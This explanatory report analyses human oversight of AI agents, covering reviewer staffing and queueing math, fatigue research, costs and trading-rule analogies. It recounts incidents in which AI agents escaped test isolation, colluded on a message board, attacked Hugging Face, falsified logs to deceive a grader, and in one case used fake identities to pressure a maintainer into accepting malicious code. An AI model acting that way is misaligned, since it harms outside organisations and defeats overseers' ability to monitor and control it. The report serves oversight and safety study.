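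The guidelines cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, and take effect in two phases. Institutions should have their governance, an inventory of their AI systems and their risk assessments in place by 7 October 2027, and their controls, including human oversight, a year later. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents, so the detailed expectations for approval steps may still change.

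The draft guidelines could lead a bank to count the same reviewer twice. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) says that under the draft, institutions rate an AI system's risk partly by "reliance", the degree of human involvement in the process that the system supports. The draft also treats human oversight as a control. A bank could rate a lending agent as less risky because a person approves its decisions, and then use that rating to justify spending less on checking whether that person reads them. Under the final version, risk assessments should similarly consider how much autonomy the institution grants the system, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026).

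Companies that sell AI to banks have begun to use "oversight" to mean setting limits for agents rather than approving their actions. IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) stresses regulators' view that human-in-the-loop controls must be "meaningful, not ceremonial". It then argues that agents work too fast for anyone to review every action, so people should design and enforce agents' operating limits. That may well be a better use of their time, but an employee who wrote the limits last month is not in the loop when an agent makes a payment today. If a bank says she is, it gives the wrong impression of who checked the payment.

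### How many reviewers the agents need

A company can estimate before it deploys any agents whether its reviewers will have time to read the requests:

reviewers needed = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

In a hypothetical company, each agent takes 20 actions an hour, the policy escalates 10% of them, and each review takes two minutes.

| | 50 agents | 1,200 agents |
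|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 1,000 | 24,000 |
| Approval requests per hour | 100 | 2,400 |
| Minutes of review per hour | 200 | 4,800 |
| Reviewers needed | 3.3 | 80 |

The larger fleet is about the size of the group of OpenAI agents that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from. The 80 reviewers are only those who must be at their desks at any moment. If the agents also run at night and at weekends, a company whose staff work 40 hours a week needs 4.2 people per desk, or 336 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

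The same formula shows the effect of hiring too few reviewers. Ten reviewers who share 2,400 requests an hour have 15 seconds for each. That is too short to telephone a supplier but long enough to press a button, so the log will still show a human decision for every request.

Two minutes is more than enough to review some work and far too short for other work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, that programs can check a coding agent's output and errors surface quickly, whereas a legal document needs assessment by a qualified practitioner. If each review takes a lawyer ten minutes, the 50 agents need nearly 17 lawyers instead of 3.3 reviewers.

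A company controls the share of actions escalated more directly than any other input, but this share is also the easiest input to misread. The consultancy McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of agents' runs when a bank takes on new customers. A run is a whole piece of work and may contain many actions, so that estimate can't be used directly in the formula as a share of actions.

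### Why requests pile up before reviewers are fully busy

Even with four reviewers for a workload of 3.3, requests can be delayed, because they arrive unevenly and a reviewer's idle time at ten o'clock can't be used for the rush at eleven. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average delay. In its simplest model, requests arrive at random and independently of each other, one reviewer takes them in order, and review times vary randomly around their average. If she can handle μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average request takes 1 ÷ (μ − λ) hours, including both the wait and the review.

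For a reviewer who handles 30 requests an hour, the formula gives these long-run averages:

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time until a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

Raising the load from 27 to 29 requests an hour triples the delay. At 30 or more, the queue keeps growing and has no stable average. Keeping every reviewer fully occupied therefore leads to long delays.

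Naming one approver for each agent makes the delays worse. If the 50 agents send 100 requests an hour to four reviewers with separate queues, each reviewer receives 25 and the average request takes 12 minutes. If the four reviewers share one queue, the average falls to about 4 minutes, because no request waits for a busy reviewer while another is idle. A company can keep individual responsibility in a shared queue by recording who took each request, but it loses the benefit of an approver who knows a particular agent's work.

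Agents' requests also do not always arrive independently. Suppose a supplier database fails and all 50 agents ask for help in the same minute. The four reviewers can handle 120 requests an hour and already receive 100, which leaves room for 20 more. Clearing the extra 50 takes about two and a half hours, during which ordinary requests also wait longer. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of multi-agent systems. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

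A long queue doesn't by itself let anything harmful through, because the agents wait. The danger comes from how the company responds to the delay. If it lets requests expire and counts expiry as approval, it removes the safeguard when reviewers are busiest. Counting expiry as refusal keeps the safeguard but stops work. The easiest response is for reviewers to spend less time on each request, which shortens the queue and makes the figures look better. A delayed approval can also be wrong by the time it takes effect. For example, a trade that was sensible at ten may not be at eleven.

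### When more escalation lets more harm through

Turan, an independent researcher, models what happens to a reviewer who keeps up with the queue but tires. Her reliability is the chance that she stops a dangerous action when she sees it. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests she has already had, and on C, the number she can handle before she tires:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points, so it is 60% at the 45th request and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

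The requests come from a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer. A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one sends her so many harmless requests that she is tired when the dangerous ones arrive. Turan tried every threshold on 125 coding actions and recorded how many dangerous ones got through, either without review or because the reviewer approved them.

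| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the company does best when the guard decides 36% of the actions alone and sends the rest to the reviewer. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions in the set then get through, compared with about 47 when every action goes to the reviewer.

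These percentages come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to people's behaviour, and he says the main result follows from that assumption. He also chose the 125 actions to be difficult, with many ambiguous or disguised commands, and one person labelled them. His "dangerous" group includes only 31 actions that the guard should have blocked outright, along with 52 that just needed approval and might be routine on another day. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of how much harm would get past a company's reviewers.

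Turan also assumes in his model that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which he acknowledges is optimistic. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, they caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If a company's reviewers miss that many from the start, escalating fewer requests to them will do little to preserve their reliability, because it is already low.

Staffing matters more in the model than the choice of threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who receives everything lets through 39%, slightly less than the 42% that a reviewer with half that capacity lets through at her best rate. The load in the formula is also a running total that never falls, so Turan's reviewer doesn't recover after a break. If the company divided the 125 actions among five fresh reviewers, each would stay within a capacity of 25 and the formula would give no misses. Turan's result is an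 argument against sending one person more than she can read, but it doesn't show that a company with enough reviewers should escalate less.

His work also raises a problem for the policy step, since people may disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles. It labeled 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. Agreement among the three roles was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts might agree more or less than that. Either way, a company can't measure its catch rate until it has decided which actions reviewers are supposed to catch.

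Turan limits his argument to judgements of this kind. When the truth emerges later, as it usually does with bank fraud, he recommends comparing the person's and the machine's decisions with the outcome and using whichever predicts better. Many of the payments SAFR covers would allow this comparison.

### What review costs

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, writes that McKinsey found human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25% for tokens. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge.

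The source, McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), says only that tokens "frequently" make up 20 to 25% of the variable costs of an agent doing a customer service task in banking. It then gives 70 to 75% for oversight. It names no bank and describes no sample or method. The figures are a consultancy's generalisation from its own analysis, not a measurement of one agent.

It also leaves out fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. A high share doesn't mean a company reviews a lot. If oversight costs $75 and tokens cost $25, and the price of tokens then halves, oversight rises from 75% to 86% of the total without anyone reviewing more requests.

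In McKinsey's example of a customer opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. Using standard benchmarks, McKinsey estimates that the total cost per customer can still fall from $50–$150 to $10–$30. This is also an illustration, but it suggests that a bank can pay for substantial oversight and still spend less than if its staff did the whole job.

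The cost share explains why managers look to oversight for savings. McKinsey advises companies to reduce exceptions and simplify the reviews that need people. A company can follow that advice by giving reviewers clearer evidence, or by raising the threshold for review so that fewer requests reach them. Both reduce costs, and the accounts won't show which one the company chose. Pan argues that banks should collect evidence on where reviewers catch material problems, where they change what an agent does, and where they only add delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for accountability even if the reviewer seldom intervenes. MongoDB sells technology to companies that build agents, so it benefits from lighter review. But the evidence Pan wants banks to collect could also show that a bank needs more reviewers.

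### Alternatives to approving each action

A company can reduce the number of requests people must review by removing permissions its agents don't need. If half of the 50 agents' requests involve such permissions, removing them cuts the work from 3.3 reviewers to 1.7. Somebody has to work out what each agent needs and keep the list up to date, and employees must do the excluded tasks themselves. Adjusting permissions from moment to moment may be harder still. An executive at a global bank told Pan that this was a difficult question that needed more study. Agents can also misuse the permissions they keep. For example, an agent allowed to pay only known suppliers can still pay one of them twice.

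Making actions reversible gives people time to correct an agent's mistakes after it acts. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes or schedule transfers for the next morning. These measures use storage and add delay, and they move the reviewer from in the loop to on the loop. Some actions can't be reversed. Once an agent has emailed customers' medical records to the wrong address, the company can't undo the disclosure.

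Sampling is a good way to find faults that repeat, such as a policy that lets the wrong actions run automatically. The 50 agents take 900 actions an hour without approval, and checking a random 2% of those means 18 reviews, or 36 minutes of work. If a fault affects 100 actions, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. A fault that happens once has a 2% chance of being sampled, and the reviewer sees it only after the damage, so sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous action.

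Reviewers can instead approve an agent's whole plan before it starts. If each of the 50 agents submits one plan an hour and each plan takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 8.3 reviewers. That is far fewer than the 33 needed to approve all 1,000 actions separately, but more than twice as many as the policy that escalates 10% requires. Anthropic's users pushed back on plans much more often than on single commands. An agent may still depart from its plan, so the company also needs software that blocks anything the reviewer didn't approve.

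Of these alternatives, only machine review can examine every action as fast as the agents act. In Anthropic's study, the classifier stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. The company pays for extra computing on each action, and the reviewing model also blocks some harmless work. Turan's results show that performance depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. On his deliberately hard set, the guard caught every dangerous action only when it also escalated nearly all the safe ones, and a stronger language model improved its performance only modestly. A reviewing model may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both come from the same developer.

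A company can combine these controls. Permissions and reversibility should come first, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. Machine review can then cover the remaining actions, with people checking a random sample of its decisions. People would need to approve only actions that are both harmful and hard to undo, such as the $48,000 transfer to a new account. Pan similarly suggests sorting actions by their effect on customers, the value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. If 1% of actions need human approval instead of 10%, the 50 agents produce ten requests an hour. One reviewer could spend five minutes on each and have ten minutes left over.

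### Actions that never reach the approver

All of these arrangements assume that the company controls the agents. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent. In what they call federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents interact over public infrastructure with no central authority. The manufacturer can require approval before its own agent pays an invoice, but not before a supplier's agent issues one, and it may not know whether a person at the supplier has seen the new bank details.

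An approval policy that checks each action separately can miss the combined effect of several actions. If transfers above $10,000 need approval, five agents can each send $9,600 to the same account, moving $48,000 without approval. Turan's guard also checks one action at a time, though he cites other researchers' tools that examine whole sequences. A company can add a rule about daily totals per recipient, but only if it anticipates this combination.

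The position of the approval gate also affects whether an agent can bypass it. Turan describes his connection to the Model Context Protocol as "cooperative" and lists enforced oversight, which an agent could not bypass, as future work. If the manufacturer places the gate in the payment system, every transfer has to pass through it. If it instead relies on the agent to request approval, an agent that finds a stored password could log in to the bank's website directly and transfer money without the approver seeing a request.

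## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it, and they didn't need approval for the commands they ran. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, but they didn't connect their agents with the attack until a week after it ended.

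Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the agents' conduct from their messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

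OpenAI did not pay the three investigators, but it set the dates they could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could redact non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how it handled its own investigation. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw and decided therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### The test and its overseers

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure what its models could do without them. For safety, it relied on isolating each agent, which was supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet.

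From 7 July, OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards than the public one.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, noticed one another's activity on a shared internal service, and began leaving messages there. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for it, so they set out to deceive the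 grader and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

OpenAI's staff were on the loop. Security software raised alerts, and on-call staff decided how to respond. OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents rather than on research tests like this one. The agents stated their plans plainly in the transcripts. One wrote that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face.

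### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Exchanged notes during training and reached the internet | An internal team observed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal service | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
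| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet and found Hugging Face users' credentials | Did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | Some remained active in OpenAI's systems | Learned of Hugging Face's disclosure and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained wide access to OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked the agents to the attack |

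People had their best chance to intervene after the alert of 27 June. Staff traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They had two weeks before the attack and evidence from a source the agents did not control, so the failure was one of judgement. They may have misjudged the alert partly because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

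Stopping that run would not by itself have prevented the attack, because the agents that carried it out started later. The decision to resume testing mattered more. By 5 July staff knew that agents had taken over the internal service. They repaired the flaw, removed the shared password from new tests and reported the problem to the software's developer. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, even though on-call staff had identified it more than a week earlier. OpenAI then approved the restart, with a single human approval covering tens of thousands of agents. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

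Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

No one at OpenAI ended the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, then disclosed it on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

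OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after an alert about a different intrusion, into its research systems. While investigating that intrusion on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It might have taken longer still to make the connection if the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July.

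### Reading 70,000 messages

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, one person would need about 1,167 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them. By the workload formula for approval requests, reading them live would have required about ten people at any moment, day and night, for five days. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, and one person reading at that rate would have finished 180.

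One minute per item is also optimistic, because the agents wrote in long strings of abbreviations and task numbers that Wijk and colleagues found hard to interpret without a lot of context. Roughly 6,000 of the items were files, mostly compressed archives that a reader would have to unpack first.

But an overseer didn't have to read them all to tell that something was wrong. OpenAI had intended these agents to work in isolation, so a single message between them was evidence that the isolation had failed. Even a small sample would have revealed the attack. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the items on the board related to Hugging Face, so five chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of those. The volume of messages therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the attack. Nobody at OpenAI was looking at the board, and the staff who had seen an earlier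 board hadn't treated it as a reason to stop.

Human capacity did limit the investigation afterwards. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model's analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was describing. In one case, it did not make clear that a deceptively labelled change to Hugging Face's code was malicious.

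Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they did not notice it doing so. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the model's errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. Their findings on the main events are better supported than their counts of what agents intended, because they could check the events against OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records.

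At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified to show one command while they ran another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The false entries were meant to fool the automated grader, and both reports found little sign that agents tried to deceive OpenAI's staff. But a human reviewer would have read the same entries, so a company that relies on logs for later review has to keep a copy that its agents can't alter.

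### Approval, monitoring and containment

OpenAI did not require approval for the agents' individual actions. A human reviewer couldn't have screened those actions, because tens of thousands of agents were running for up to several days and most of their legitimate work consisted of hacking commands. The reviewer would have had to pick out the few commands aimed at the wrong target.

Automated review might have done better. OpenAI sells a feature called auto-review, which checks an agent's riskier commands much as the classifier in Claude Code does. OpenAI later tested it on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI already knew which runs to test. OpenAI also reports that its filters for dangerous cyber activity would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. This finding is of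 limited use because the filters would also have flagged the hacking that the test was designed to measure.

A narrower rule could have held every attempt to log in to another company's systems until a person approved it. These agents had no legitimate reason to make such attempts, so the rule should have produced almost no requests in normal use. A system outside the agents' control would have had to enforce it, because the agents would not have asked for approval. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct. They found between three and six, but none of those agents alerted one. Some had reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, others that they had no way to do it.

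The agents asked each other for approval. They developed conventions for claiming a shared resource, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. One agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. In another case, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Vetoes sometimes changed the method, but the attack continued because the agents reviewing a plan had the same goal as the agent proposing it.

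The monitoring failure was the one that people could have corrected. OpenAI's staff received usable warnings in June and July and had the power to stop the tests. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have given its security team another warning more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to stop the tests, provided the team treated the warning differently from the one on 27 June.

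No reviewer could have fixed the containment failure during the test. The agents exploited flaws that OpenAI did not know about, and they could cross the boundary without a person's approval. People could have reduced the danger beforehand by giving isolated agents fewer shared services, or by keeping the tests closed after 5 July until someone had explained how the agents were communicating. Such decisions about whether and how to run a system need one well-informed person with authority, rather than a reviewer who can keep pace with the agents.

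### How long other incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI learned in August of an earlier incident, on 18 June, involving a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The fourth case in the table comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

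| Incident | Activity began | Responsible organisation knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | At least 44 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | By 30 July | Up to four months |
| AISI, open-source project | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, because a company may know about a breach for some time before disclosing it. Even the shortest delay in the table is long compared with the time the agents needed at Hugging Face, where they went from running a first command on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A person on the loop who learns of an attack after three days can limit further damage and warn the victims, but she can't prevent the attack.

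### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) includes a case in which a person did stop an agent. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters and allowed internet access, so these agents, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to escape. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

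In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. Strangers can submit changes to such projects, but a maintainer has to approve each one before it is added. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it.

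The maintainer was in the loop in the strict sense, and all five conditions held. The code could not affect the project's users until the maintainer approved it, and a refusal was final. The maintainer could read the code itself instead of relying on the agent's description. The proposal came from a stranger, which gives a reviewer more reason to be suspicious than a request from a tool she has chosen to use, and the maintainer had little to lose by refusing it. By contrast, the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were answering prompts from an agent that was doing their own work.

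One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers catch malicious code from agents, and AISI doesn't report how often they accept it. The agent also tried to distort the reviewer's judgement by using false identities to make the change appear to have independent support. A more capable agent might have written code that looked harmless, or argued for it more convincingly.

AISI doesn't treat the refusal as proof that its arrangements worked. It writes that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The vigilance came from outsiders, the maintainer and a member of the public who opened suspicious code in a secure environment. Neither had agreed to take part in AISI's test, and AISI had not planned to depend on them. AISI's own staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general network monitoring, three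 days after the activity began, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and has since restricted its research systems' internet access. It is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and aims to cover every system in which a model can use tools.

The most important change for human oversight is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can establish that the alert about it is false. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they then have another 30 minutes to check the alert. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. On 27 June the test could continue unless staff decided to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, because they had confirmed that the alert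 was real.

Pausing a test within an hour of detection is fast enough to interrupt a 13-hour attack. The rule still depends on the quality of the alerts. If most are false, staff will get used to dismissing them, and a researcher whose experiment is about to be paused has a reason to want the alert to be false. OpenAI is therefore also defining in advance which behaviour requires escalation and who has the authority to stop a test, so that the decision depends less on whoever is on call.

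Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses reduced the danger while they lasted, but pausing doesn't help a company notice the next incident sooner.

AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test, and its evaluators must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It will also check that tasks have a solution, because in some of its runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed. This is a small job for a human reviewer, who can do it before the test without time pressure and has a limited number of tasks to read. It removes one of the pressures that preceded both AISI's incident and OpenAI's.

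OpenAI is building a system that would automatically end a test if the people it pages do not answer within a short time.

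## Systems too fast for approval: share trading, air defence and cyber defence

Automatic stops like the one OpenAI is building are already compulsory in European share trading, where software sends orders far faster than anyone could approve them. Crews defending ships against missiles face the same lack of time, and security companies claim that network defenders now do too. In all three fields, people remain responsible for what the machine does, but they make most of their decisions before it starts or after it stops.

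### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a broker in New Jersey that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. For about 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that neither Knight nor its customers wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

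The fault was in Knight's router, a program that divides a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had previously switched Power Peg on. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

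When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept trading because it no longer had a counter to stop it. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

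People were also on the loop once trading began. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to an order. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't show account limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made some of its figures inaccurate. The account collected trades from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from.

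Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the firm's $6.65 billion of positions had built up evenly, and all in that account, they would have passed the limit in less than a second, so only software could have enforced it. A quick human decision would still have helped a great deal. At that rate, cutting off the router after one minute would have left Knight with about $150 million of unwanted positions, roughly 2% of the eventual total.

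### What the trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent such losses. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their controls must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an obviously wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011) generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so that a customer trading through it can't loosen them. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't set a time limit in seconds for alerts or expressly require a kill function, which cancels orders immediately in an emergency.

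Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and judged them sufficient. They had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found that this was not the same as certifying that the firm's controls complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

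*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) is more specific about what software must do and where a person has to decide.

| Moment | Automatic control | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Before an algorithm is used | Preset limits on orders, positions, and the number of securities and markets | A person designated by senior management authorises its use and any substantial update |
| Before an order leaves the firm | Blocks on orders outside set prices, values or volumes | In exceptional cases, a designated person may release a blocked order after the risk team has verified it |
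| During trading | Alerts within five seconds of an event | The trader in charge and an independent risk team monitor in real time |
| After a set number of repeated executions | The trading system switches off | A designated employee decides whether to switch it on again |
| In an emergency | A kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Compliance staff have access to it, or can always reach someone who does |

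In share trading, people are in the loop when they authorise an algorithm, release a blocked order or restart a system. These decisions are rare, and trading can wait for them. While the algorithms trade, people are on the loop. The risk team must not report to the trader it watches, which avoids the kind of conflict of interest a developer has when she approves commands in her own task. The regulation also requires firms to train staff, to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge those who run the algorithms, and to test their controls every year under twice the heaviest load of the previous six months. Such a test should find faults like the lag in Knight's monitoring screen during heavy trading.

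Limits that apply before an order leaves the firm have to prevent most of the harm, because the alert and the kill function can only shorten an incident. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in the five seconds that the regulation allows for an alert. A kill function cancels orders that are still waiting, but Knight's trades were complete within moments, and a firm can get out of a completed trade only by making another. The stop button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act can't undo what a system has already done either.

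A firm can't escape these rules by adding a person to approve orders. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, issued non-binding guidance that treats the regulation's requirements as still in force, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In ESMA's view, a firm still meets the definition of algorithmic trading when a trader authorises orders before they go to an exchange, because the algorithm has chosen the price, timing or quantity. The trader's approval is an extra check, and the automatic limits apply regardless. The draft Singapore guidelines, by contrast, could let a bank rate a system as less risky because a person is involved.

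ESMA also ranks blocks above warnings. According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS, firms must have "hard blocks", which stop an order that breaks a limit, while ESMA strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader before the order goes out. That ranking fits Anthropic's tester study, in which most people clicked past a dangerous command.

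Neither regulator has published a count of the errors that these rules prevented. After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that firms often implemented and governed them differently from one another, and not always robustly.

### Air defence and the meaning of human judgement

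Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in 50 seconds. If eight arrive together, an officer who must approve each interception has about six seconds per missile, even before allowing for the time an interceptor needs to reach its target. Some ships therefore carry defences that can detect, select and fire at incoming missiles by themselves once the crew has switched them on.

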